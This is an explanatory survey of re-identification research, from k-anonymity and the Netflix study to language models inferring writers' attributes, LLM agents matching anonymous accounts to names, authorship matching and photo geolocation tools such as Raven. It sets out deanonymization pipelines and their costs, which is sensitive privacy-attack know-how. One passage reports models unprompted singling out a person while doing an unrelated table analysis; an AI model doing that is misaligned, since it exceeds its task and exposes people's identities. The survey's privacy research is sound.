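Suppose a neighbor knows that a woman born in 1965 and living in 02138 is in the data. The neighbor can't tell which of two records is hers, but both list hypertension, so the neighbor still learns her diagnosis. Only the men born in 1965 have any protection, and even for them the table leaves just two possibilities. Making the groups larger doesn't help if everyone in a group still has the same illness. A later refinement called l-diversity therefore requires several different sensitive values in each group.

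A harder problem is that k-anonymity requires the publisher to decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. That is feasible for a hospital table with a few demographic columns. But Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that in the Netflix data, any film could be one that a colleague happened to mention or one that a subscriber would rather keep private. Most subscribers' records did not closely match anyone else's, even when the researchers compared only which films people had rated, not the ratings or dates. Making the records alike would have meant deleting most of what made the data useful.

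### How real is the risk?

Some data protection specialists think these studies have made re-identification look easier than it is. They include Daniel Barth-Jones, who re-examined the Weld case in 2012, and Khaled El Emam, who has spent much of his career measuring re-identification risks in health data.

One of their objections is that a record can be unique in a sample without being unique in the population. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an insurer that publishes 1,000 of its 100,000 customers' records. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee, and the insurer replies that it could belong to any of the 99,000 people left out. The Cambridge voter list had a similar gap, since a man who had not registered to vote could have shared Weld's birth date.

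This objection is sound for records with few details, but much weaker for detailed ones. The Rocher model estimates the chance that a match is wrong, and for a detailed record that chance is often tiny. In the Netflix data, a lead of 28 standard deviations would be hard to explain by a double who happened to be missing. For records with few details, however, the model puts the chance that Sweeney had the wrong man at 23 percent, and Golle's table shows that hardly anyone is unique on birth year, sex and ZIP code.

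The critics also insist that being unique is different from being named. Someone still has to find a second source that contains both the name and the same details, and many people appear in no such source. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* accordingly tries to estimate the chance of a correct match in an actual attack, where other work relies on a proxy. Actual attempts have had very mixed results:

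- Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their DNA data online. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42 percent, and 97 percent of the names were right if nicknames counted.
- The UK's Office for National Statistics commissioned an attack on two of its social surveys. For the Labour Force Survey, researchers spent about three hours or more searching the web for each of 50 people known to be in the data. They found the right record for 6, and for 12 after they had bought commercial data.
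- Another team tried to identify 500 patients from an anonymized report on a clinical trial. In 170 hours it came up with six possible matches and had little confidence in any of them.

The largest recent test involved Google searches. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search data with competitors, and El Emam's group tried to break the anonymization. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six built profiles of 98,501 real people, mostly from public event programs, and used language models to look for their searches. Google staff checked the proposed matches. The team had found searches by 0.094 percent of its targets, or about 93 people. Each verified match took about three hours and cost about €105.

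D'Entremont and colleagues judged the risk insignificant because it was below 0.47 percent, a threshold they had derived from regulators' guidance. Alphabet paid for the study, but it did not obviously want a low figure, since its own testers had reported identifying several people in under two hours under an earlier version of the rules. The test probably understates what a determined person could do. For ethical reasons the team could not look for friends or relatives, and it bought no data and contacted nobody. Even so, the results clearly support the distinction between having a unique record and being named. Uniqueness measures how many people someone with the right outside information could find, and such information is often missing.

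The remaining objection, that many famous demonstrations attacked poorly protected data, is mostly true. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with each user's searches grouped under a code number, and journalists soon identified one user. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* attributes the exposure of taxi drivers in New York to poor technique. Netflix said it had altered some ratings, but when Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records, they found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other.

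The Google data had much stronger protection. Alphabet had to remove account numbers and the time of day, and split search histories into fragments of at most three related queries. It also had to drop any query mentioning something that fewer than about 50 signed-in users had searched for. The low success rate is evidence that such measures work, but it doesn't show that unprotected logs are safe.

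Another reply to the critics is that a low average risk can hide a high risk for unusual people. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) found that the people most at risk were those who had a unique combination of sex and age on their block and also differed from their neighbors in race or ethnicity. The Census Bureau had swapped some records to protect such people, but had not realized how many there were. D'Entremont and colleagues accept the general point, noting that a risk that is insignificant on average may not be insignificant for every user.

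### Running and meal diaries

The critics' point about poor protection should not much reassure users of narrow tools, because a working app usually needs its users' full histories. Anyone who steals, buys or is sent those histories may get something closer to the AOL data than to the Google data. Often they will not need to re-identify anyone, as in the reported Cal AI leak, where the files contained names as well as dates of birth.

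A running diary is among the easiest logs to trace to a person, even without names. One recorded run contains hundreds of place-and-time points, far more precise than those from phone antennas. Many runs start and finish at the runner's door, so the log contains a home address, and public records often link an address to a name. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that someone who had phone users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35 percent of them from the two antennas each person used most, probably those nearest home and work. An exact starting point should identify people more reliably than an antenna that serves a whole neighborhood.

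A meal diary is more like the Netflix data, because it is a long list of dated choices in which an unusual dish does more to identify the user than a cheese sandwich does. A few entries would probably single out most users, although none of these studies tested that. Putting a name to the diary is harder, because few people publish what they ate and when, whereas IMDb users publish what they watched. People who share the user's meals are best placed to do it. When the Office for National Statistics asked its own staff to find people in the 2021 census results, 59 of the 81 identifications they claimed were of family and friends, and about half of the 81 were correct.

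A vendor might try to protect either diary by giving each user a new code number every week, but a user's habits can link the codes. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) describes a model that matched one week of a household's electricity use to another week under a different code. The model's accuracy fell as the number of households grew, but the researchers still considered it a risk even with 67,309 households. Someone who runs the same loop every Tuesday, or eats the same breakfast every day, may be just as easy to follow from one code to the next.

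## What language models infer from ordinary text

A program can compare hospital tables or film ratings column by column, but until recently a person had to read letters, forum posts and transcripts to learn anything about their writers, and that was seldom worth the trouble. Language models can now do this reading with little human effort. They can often guess a writer's age or home city from remarks about something else, and under favorable conditions they can find the writer's name. However, most of the evidence concerns people who left many posts online, and a grammar checker or translator may receive only one letter.

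### Guessing attributes from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a comment complaining about getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". The comment didn't mention a city, but the hook turn is a traffic maneuver used mainly in Melbourne. GPT-4 named Melbourne and explained why. The researchers made up the comment to avoid exposing anyone, but modelled it closely on real ones.

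The main experiment used 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, or about 11 per person. The researchers read each profile and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, how certain they were and how hard each inference was. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5 percent of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was correct 95.2 percent of the time. It was much more accurate on some attributes than on others.

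| Attribute | GPT-4's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles. They estimate that a model could do the same work 240 times faster, in about half an hour, at a hundredth of the cost. Unlike the models, the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in hard cases. Working only from the comments, GPT-4 still got many of the 51 answers that the readers had found only through a forum's name. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and even in 2023 accuracy rose with model size. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51 percent and the largest 66 percent.

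The 85.5 percent measures agreement with a careful human reader, because nobody asked the 520 users whether the labels were true. The researchers also scored only those attributes about which they had been at least "quite certain". Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the test covered 1,066 of them, about a quarter. For the rest, a careful reader had found too little to go on, even though the comments came from forums that the researchers had picked as likely to reveal personal details. So when an attentive reader can infer an attribute from a text, a model usually can too, but the researchers did not try to measure how often ordinary texts make this possible.

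### Which posts give an attribute away

Real profiles whose writers' attributes are known are scarce, as *Beyond PII* (2025) points out, and publishing them would expose those people. Much of the later work therefore uses SynthPAI, a public collection of synthetic comment histories that Yukhymenko and colleagues released in 2024. It has 300 invented authors, with labels for the same eight attributes.

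Some of those answers are easy to guess without any evidence. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), guessing a typical age for every SynthPAI author came within five years 24 percent of the time. A classifier came within five years for 48 percent of the authors without seeing their comments. It used only a small sample of the numbers that a language model held in memory after reading the comments. Deleting a text would therefore give incomplete protection if a company kept the model's internal record of it.

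In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to find which posts make an inference possible. Their program breaks each post into people, places and ideas, links these in a network, and cites the posts behind each answer. It inferred 86.7 percent of attributes correctly on SynthPAI. On PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories, it scored 84.6 percent, but that test covered only the age and sex of 208 users. The PANDORA labels come from tags users attached to their own accounts, so they are better evidence than a reader's guess. Khan and colleagues removed comments in which users stated their age or sex.

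The scoring was fairly generous, since the right country could count even when the model missed the city. The network did not improve accuracy over giving a model the whole history at once, as Staab and colleagues had done. That method scored 88.7 percent on SynthPAI and 92.1 percent on PANDORA. The network's advantage is that it shows which posts contain the evidence. On PANDORA, a typical inference rested on about 3 percent of a user's posts. Given only those posts, a model still recovered the attribute 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for an equal number of random posts by the same user. Random guessing would do better than 7.5 percent for sex, so the model presumably often gave no answer.

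Khan and colleagues then took 30 PANDORA users whose attributes the program had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. Using only the remaining posts, its success rate fell from 100 percent to 73.3 percent. Deleting the same number of random posts lowered it to 88.3 percent. The cited posts therefore account for about 15 points of the drop, and the rest came from the rerun itself or from having slightly less text. A long history seems to contain a few very revealing posts and many weaker hints that can replace them.

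Language models infer personal details much less accurately for some groups than for others. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people identified themselves, then had a language model guess these details from the rest. The model misidentified half of the women as men. It assigned about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it did not correctly guess the age of anyone 45 or over.

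The histories averaged nearly 1,200 messages before the removal, so lack of text was not the cause. The model seems to have assumed that a typical user was young, male and Western. People who fit that assumption are more exposed to correct inferences, while others are more likely to get a false profile. An average accuracy, such as the 85.5 percent for Reddit, doesn't show this difference.

### From a description to a name

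Guesses about someone's job, city and hobbies are also quasi-identifiers, details that can identify a person when combined. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a four-stage method to test whether models could identify a person from such a description.

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarizes whatever might set that person apart, such as career, interests or writing habits.
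2. Search: the program converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. It then retrieves the candidates closest to the person it is looking for.
3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the description and picks the likeliest, or none.
4. Calibrate: the program gives each proposed match a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold.

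The overall plan follows the Netflix study, but the starting point is whatever people happened to write instead of a table of ratings.

In one test, Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent of the people. Extraction and search found 4.4 percent, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1 percent. Embeddings produced good shortlists but were seldom enough to identify the right candidate.

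The method did far worse when people had revealed little besides their taste in films. Lermen and colleagues compared 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the site's main film forum with their posts in smaller film forums, using only the films mentioned and the opinions expressed. At 99 percent precision, the method correctly matched 2.8 percent of users, and the Netflix method matched none. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90 percent precision, the method matched 3.1 percent of those users, but 48.1 percent of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

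These tests gave the program a list of candidates. In another test, an agent (a language model that can carry out a task in many steps) had only the open web. It had to identify 338 Hacker News users from descriptions that left out names, account names and personal web addresses. It named 226 correctly, or 67 percent, and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90 percent. For most of the others it gave no name. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, it correctly identified between 25 and 52 percent, with a precision between 72 and 90 percent.

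Each attempt to identify a Hacker News user cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. Each verified match in the test on Google's search data had cost far more, partly because that data was much better protected. A suspicious employer or a jealous former partner could afford a search that costs a few dollars.

The agent also identified people whose names the researchers did not already know. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the transcripts of the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people. The researchers had to check the names by hand and judged 9 correct, a precision of 82 percent, but they could not be certain.

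### Conditions that made the tests easier

The Hacker News users in these tests had all linked to their LinkedIn pages from their Hacker News profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, but people who never tried to hide their identity probably write more about their employers and projects than people who do. Lermen and colleagues accept that this inflates recall. They argue that it should not inflate the number of wrong guesses, because a cautious program should make no more errors on an average profile than on an easy one.

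Even if that is right, precision also depends on what share of the people sought are among the candidates, just as precision in detecting an illness depends on how common the illness is. In most of the tests, everyone sought was among the candidates. If only 1 percent were, and a program found 45 percent of those people but named a wrong account for 0.5 percent of the others, more than half of the accounts it named would be wrong.

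Lermen and colleagues studied this problem using Reddit histories split into an earlier and a later part. They added 5,000 people who had no match. They calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find about 9 percent of those matches at 90 percent precision.

The test was too small to support that conclusion. Because matches are so rare, the conclusion holds only if the program wrongly names an account for at most about one in a million people who don't have one, and a trial on 5,000 such people can't measure a rate that low. Even with no errors in the trial, the true error rate could be one in 2,000, which would put precision below 2 percent. The result for rare matches is therefore a guess, though the results for people known to be on the list are reliable.

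A longer list of candidates also lowers success, though slowly. In the LinkedIn test, at 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45 percent with a million. Nobody has tested that, and a pool that large would contain many more people with similar careers.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that the models had also seen the Reddit and Hacker News posts during training, though probably not the LinkedIn profiles. In the LinkedIn test, more reasoning raised recall at 99 percent precision from 36.0 to 45.1 percent, which would be surprising if the models were relying only on memorized text. Even if memorization did contribute to the results, the risk would remain, because a company that trains on public forums gains the same advantage in real use. But the results would then be a poor guide to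 private documents, which a model is less likely to have seen.

### Follow-up experiments

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran an agent on the same scientists' interviews and identified six people. Li's earlier study had also identified six, though nobody knows whether they were the same six. In successful cases, the agent used a description of laboratory methods to identify a narrow research field, then searched its publications for the one author whose role and dates fitted. In one interview, a remark about research philosophy was nearly identical to a sentence on the scientist's public profile.

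Ko and colleagues also re-examined the AOL searches of 2006. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which users had searched for their own name. The agent identified 10 of the 40 people, judging by public records that matched the searches. Because the researchers had picked promising histories, the result is weak evidence about the typical AOL user, but it shows that a model can now do routinely what took journalists some effort in 2006.

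In another experiment, models sometimes identified people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave three models pairs of small tables, one of them anonymized, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 singled out that person in 46 of 60 trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 8. Telling Claude to protect privacy cut its rate to 7 percent. Each table had only ten rows, so this was far easier than finding a stranger in a large log. Still, a vendor that uses a model to study its customers could link their records by accident.

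### Matching texts by the same author

Writers can also be recognized from text that reveals no facts about their lives. Authorship matching compares an unsigned text with others, looking for similar wording, style or topics. A match with a signed text identifies the writer.

Academic peer review makes a good test because each anonymous review is a single document. For *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) collected 298 reviews from journals that publish reviewers' names, and removed the names. For each review, their program ranked a median of 414 papers from the same broad field, exactly one of which was by the reviewer. It compared the review with each paper's title, abstract, and author reply to peer reviewers.

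The reviewer's paper ranked first for 34.6 percent of reviews, and for 56.4 percent when a stronger model did the final ranking. Random ranking would have put it first for 0.5 percent. One document can therefore be enough to identify its writer, at least when it is full of specialist vocabulary and the writer is known to be one of a few hundred people. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the search to tens of thousands of texts and reports accuracy "well above chance" on anonymized reviews.

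In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) used even less text. They showed models only the title and abstract of a paper and asked which of five researchers had written it. The best model was right 42 percent of the time and human researchers 11 percent. Blind guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, which is a fairer comparison for the model than the humans' below-chance score, although Gloire and Mitra stress the nearly fourfold difference between the model and the humans.

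The model's success depended heavily on who the other four candidates were. When they came from unrelated fields, its shortlist averaged fewer than two of the five names and included the author in 84 percent of cases. When they were close colleagues in the same specialty, the shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the author in only 51 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for a random shortlist of that length. By this measure, the model recognized the topic but could not distinguish between people who work on it.

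### What changes when a tool sees one document

A grammar checker, translator or transcriber may receive only a single email or recording, and the studies of Reddit histories do not show how much that reduces the risk. The best evidence on the effect of length comes from authorship matching. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models could find another text by the same author among 21,808 candidates in ten languages. The table gives the results for the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

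| Length of the text | Same author among the top five |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tokens | 13.5% |
| 11 to 100 tokens | 20.2% |
| 101 to 500 tokens | 43.9% |
| More than 500 tokens | 54.3% |

By this measure, a full-page letter is about four times as easy to match as a single short sentence. But Huang and colleagues caution that the longer texts also differed in genre and language, and genre had a large effect. The best model for each genre matched 84 percent of research papers but only 12 percent of shopping reviews. Ten tokens can hardly convey a personal style, and a simple comparison of letter sequences beat Llama on the shortest texts, matching 15.7 percent. Repeated phrases or topics therefore probably explain much of the success there.

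The same benchmark shows that finding one writer among many is harder than comparing two texts. The best model for judging whether two texts shared an author reached an AUC of 0.968. With its threshold set so that false matches and missed matches occurred at equal rates, it wrongly matched 7.6 percent of pairs by different authors. At that rate, comparing one unsigned letter with all 21,808 candidates would produce more than 1,600 false matches. A grammar checker's vendor would have the same problem if it searched all its customers for the writer of an anonymous letter.

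There is no comparable evidence for personal attributes, because none of these experiments measured how accuracy changes as the same person's text gets longer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes tests on single synthetic comments in which models that accept longer inputs tended to guess better. But the researchers varied the models, not the comments, and they warn against treating the result as an effect of longer text.

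The PANDORA experiment suggests that the choice of document may matter more than its length. A few revealing posts were enough for about half of the inferences, while the same number of random posts was almost useless. A letter to a school about a child's absence probably reveals more about the writer than a much longer product description. Nobody seems to have measured this, but people may also use grammar checkers and translators most for important letters, such as job applications and messages to a doctor or landlord, which tend to contain more personal detail than a typical forum post.

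Research on identifying a writer's native language most closely resembles a grammar checker's situation. Mistakes and word choices in a learner's English can hint at the learner's first language, and a standard test of this uses single essays averaging 348 words. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023) gave this test to OpenAI's models without special training for it. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) adds shorter essays, averaging 193 words, from Write & Improve, a service that gives learners feedback on their writing.

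These tests are easier than real use in one respect. The essay writers have one of only nine or eleven first languages, in equal numbers, whereas a real tool's users have many first languages and include plenty of native speakers. A vendor using the same model would therefore guess wrong more often, especially for rare languages. A correct guess may indicate a user's national origin, which the user did not mention and which the tool does not need for correcting grammar.

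The interviews with scientists are the closest evidence for transcription tools, since each agent worked from the transcript of one conversation. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 people from such transcripts; those 9 were 7 percent of the 125 scientists in the collection. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work under their own names. An agent would have fewer public records to match with a recording of a family dinner, though the people at the table might call each other by name.

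Short exchanges with a chatbot gave much weaker results. Ko and colleagues selected 30 of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions that seemed relevant to privacy. Their agent saw all 30 together and identified one of the people who had supplied the sessions, a group of at most 12. The selection left out sessions that were mostly grammar correction or debugging, so the experiment can't show how much those would reveal.

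A tool could make up for a short first input by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with the hidden aim of learning its users' age, sex and home location. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot was right 59 percent of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users. Follow-up questions would seem natural from a calorie counter or symptom checker but odd from a spelling checker.

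A vendor that stores what it receives under an account can also draw inferences from more than one document. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which the system inferred more attributes, and the risk of identification rose, when it had access to more of a person's activity. A tenancy agreement, a school report and a hospital letter translated under one account begin to form a history like the ones in the Reddit studies, but with more private contents.

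## What photographs reveal about place

A single local expression, such as Melbourne's "hook turn", can reveal a writer's city. A photograph usually contains many more such clues, and people who send one to a single-purpose tool rarely choose what is in the background.

A company that receives a photo has three ways to learn where it was taken. The file may contain the coordinates, which phones often record. The picture may show clues, such as signs, plants, road markings, electrical sockets or the view from a window. Or the company may compare the photo with others whose locations it knows and find one that shows the same place. Removing the coordinates from the file prevents only the first.

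Users can't easily tell whether a tool identified a place from the picture itself or from data attached to it. One person whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed in China sent a chatbot only a photo and was alarmed when it displayed the place and the sender's name. This participant suspected that the app had read the phone's photo album. Another said that a model had named the street in a picture of a pigeon. The study recorded what people believed, so it doesn't show which source either answer came from.

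### From clues to a place

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It has learned from its training material which plants, alphabets and road markings go with which places, so it can guess a location without being trained for that task. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the process into stages to see how it works. The model first lists the clues in the picture and how certain it is of each. It then picks the most likely country, and within that a state, a city, a neighborhood and a street, searching the web for places that fit. If it lacks the evidence to go further, it gives a less precise answer.

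In one example, a photo shows a modern shopping street with signs for Sephora and Blue Nile and, faintly in the distance, Pinstripes. All three are chains, so no single sign reveals the location. From the buildings, road markings and shops, the model narrowed the location to the United States, then Texas, then a development in Austin where all three have branches. Together, the signs worked like quasi-identifiers, but for a place instead of a person.

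Shi and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model. When its guess was within 1 km, it had cited signs in 69 percent of cases, small street fixtures in 66 percent and architecture in 56 percent. When it got only the region right, it had relied mostly on the type of surroundings, the plants and the climate. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer, but another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they erased the revealing clues, the share of photos that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, placed within 1 km fell from 17 to 11 percent, while the share within 25 km fell only from 48 to 44 percent. Small details therefore matter most for finding the street, and the general scenery is often enough to find the city.

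### Matching against other pictures

An image-matching system can locate a photograph without interpreting a sign or recognizing a plant. It converts each picture into an embedding, as the programs that matched online accounts did with text, and copies the location of the picture in its database with the most similar embedding. It can be very precise where the database covers the same place, but it has little basis for an estimate elsewhere.

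Other specialized systems divide the Earth into cells and learn to pick the one where a photo was taken. The best known was PIGEON, which Stanford students built in 2023. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that it had beaten Trevor Rainbolt, a star player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street scenes are. Schneier, in *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos*, quotes a reporter who tried PIGEON on five unpublished travel photos. PIGEON placed a San Francisco street within a few blocks and a Yellowstone campsite within about 35 miles, but missed another location by more than a hundred miles.

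Published scores for specialized photo-location systems are often too high. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five common tests. In four of them, most of the test photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the systems' training data or reference store. One person's pictures tend to share a camera, habits and regions, so a system can succeed by recognizing the photographer. A simple matching system placed 19 percent of a set of Flickr photos within 1 km of where they were taken. When the researchers removed the test photographers' other pictures from its reference store, the figure fell to 8 percent. Two general-purpose models that used no store then outranked every specialized system.

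This flaw in the tests would be an advantage for a company that keeps its users' photos. If someone once sent a photo of a garden with coordinates attached, the company could use it to locate a later photo of the same garden that had none. Jiang and colleagues studied public photo collections, so the size of the advantage for an app vendor is unknown.

### How close the models come

Researchers measure the distance between the guess and the true location, then report the share of photos that fall within certain limits. They usually call 1 km street level, 25 km city level, 200 km regional level and 750 km country level. The limits vary, and *VeilLens* (2026) counts a city as correct only within 10 km. The labels can also make a result sound more precise than it is, since a circle with a radius of 25 km covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres, more than Greater London.

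The average error can make a model seem less accurate than it usually is, because a few guesses are on the wrong continent. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash had a mean error of 521 km, but half of its guesses were within 9.2 km of the correct location.

The table gives results for models from 2025 and 2026. Jiang and colleagues ran the tests on Flickr photos and street views. Shi and colleagues ran the test on 525 ordinary outdoor scenes without famous landmarks. The California results come from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026).

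| Model | Photos | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Flickr | 24% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Flickr | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Street views | 7% | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Street views | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Ordinary outdoor scenes | 26% | 58% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary outdoor scenes | 17% | 48% | 67% |
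| GPT-5 | California | 20% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | California | 23% | 50% | 70% |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the photos and methods differed. Jiang and colleagues simply asked for coordinates. Shi and colleagues used their staged method with web searches, which cost less than 20 cents per photo. GPT-5-mini placed 17 percent of the photos within 1 km with that method, but only 8 percent when asked a plain question. The newer models in the table might therefore do better with more elaborate methods.

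The street views are the best available evidence of how well models can locate an ordinary road or suburb, but even the low scores on them overstate this ability. Of the 5,000 pictures, 274 had GPS coordinates printed on the image, where a model could read them. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 348 pictures within 1 km of their true location. If it read all the printed coordinates correctly, it placed only 74 of the other 4,726 that closely, or 1.6 percent. It named the right country for 66 percent of all the street views.

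Holiday photos are much easier to locate. Light Stalking's *Removing Exif Data Is No Longer Enough* reports a test by the security software company McAfee in which the model Qwen3 VL 30B identified the city and country in 91 percent of 21,236 travel photos. An older Qwen model of similar size placed only 13 percent of the Flickr photos within 25 km. The newer model is probably better, but a gap that large suggests the choice of photos mattered too. McAfee also sells privacy products, so its figure is at most weak evidence of how well models locate tourist scenes.

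### Privacy International's study

The choice of photos matters just as much in the study that has probably done most to bring this risk to public attention, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (February 2026). It came out of a project by the campaign group and three universities, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment behind it in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. They removed the metadata from four sets of photos and asked 25 models where each photo was taken, by country, city, neighborhood and exact location.

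The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61 percent of the photos in one set within 1 km of where they were taken. The photos in that set resembled social media posts, and about 85 percent contained text, so the model could often read a shop or street name. It placed 23 percent of one set of Flickr photos and 19 percent of another within 1 km. It placed only 12 percent of 500 street views from around the world within 100 km.

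The street-view result contradicts the claim in Privacy International's summary that such models can locate "any given photo" with striking speed and accuracy. The 61 percent figure is still worrying for people who post pictures of their evenings out, because those pictures tend to include signs and menus.

The report lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, profiling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the immediate risks. It also warns that companies might make money from the locations they infer. Privacy International wants common approaches to assessing and reducing the risks, and rules that make clear who is accountable. These concerns apply to less accurate models too, since a model that is right about one photo in five can still locate many people if someone runs it on millions of photos.

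### Locating a room

Private rooms offer fewer clues. The type of electrical socket narrows the list of countries, and furniture may suggest a region. *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (2024), a review, says indoor photos are hard to locate because rooms are cluttered and objects hide one another. Shi and colleagues left out indoor photos.

A view through a window makes an indoor photo easier to locate. For *Inside Out Visual Place Recognition* (2021), researchers collected indoor photos from Amsterdam that showed the street outside, to match against outdoor panoramas of the city. They picked 500 suitable test photos by hand, all with a panorama taken nearby, so the test covered only photos that had a match to find. A photo of a houseplant on a windowsill with a church tower behind it would suit this method well.

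An indoor photo that shows no window can also be matched to a home if someone has published pictures of the room. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in October, reports that a tool called Raven lets police find the home in an interior photo. Its maker, Graylark Technologies, has sold access to the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office. Cox concluded that the tool was clearly using data from property-listing sites such as Zillow and Airbnb.

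Bot Mutiny's *Raven (GeoSpy) Pitches Police on Interior Photo Geolocation* (2026) summarizes the evidence in Cox's article. In a promotional video, Raven traced a photo of a washer and dryer to a rental home in Charlotte, North Carolina, and the top result included text from the home's Airbnb listing. Raven also traced a bathroom photo to a listing on the rental site Vrbo. In an older video, it found a San Francisco address and returned interior photos identical to some on Zillow. Airbnb replied that it removes location metadata from listing photos and lets hosts show only an approximate location, but neither measure prevents someone from recognizing the room.

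These were the company's own demonstrations, and they don't show how often Raven fails or picks the wrong house. The Miami-Dade office had earlier said that its use of the tool was "largely exploratory" and had produced no significant breakthroughs or arrests. The method also depends on the listings, so it is unlikely to locate a tenant whose flat has never appeared online. It might locate someone who bought a house last year if the seller's photos are still online and the bathroom looks the same.

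Members of the public used the tool before police did. According to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, they had used an earlier version, GeoSpy, for months. Some asked in Graylark's chat group for help stalking women, and the company restricted access the day after 404 Media contacted it.

### From a neighborhood to an address

Without such matches, even a good guess is rarely precise enough to identify an address. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24 percent of the Flickr photos within 1 km of their true location, but only 7.5 percent within 100 metres and 0.6 percent within 10 metres.

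Knowing someone's neighborhood can still be very useful for identifying them when combined with other information. In a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 1 km contains about 6,300 people. Knowing that a person lives there provides about 20 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world. A birth date provides most of the rest. If birth dates were spread evenly over 78 years, about four in five of the 6,300 people would have one that nobody else in the circle shared. A correctly located photo of a garden lunch may therefore be more identifying in a calorie counter that collects dates of birth than in the hands of a stranger. This requires the photo to show the user's own neighborhood, which a single picture can't prove.

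### Personal details in pictures without people

A photograph of a room or a street can reveal more than where it was taken. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer facts about a picture's owner from details other than people in the picture. They collected images posted online and had people label them with the owners' personal attributes. The best of seven models inferred these attributes with 77.6 percent accuracy, and more capable models generally did better.

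People assigned the labels by looking at the same kind of evidence, so the score has the same limits as the one for Reddit comments. The result still suggests that blurring faces offers limited protection, since a certificate on the wall or a child's drawing on the fridge remains visible.

### Which tools receive such pictures

Several kinds of narrow tool routinely receive pictures with evidence of place:

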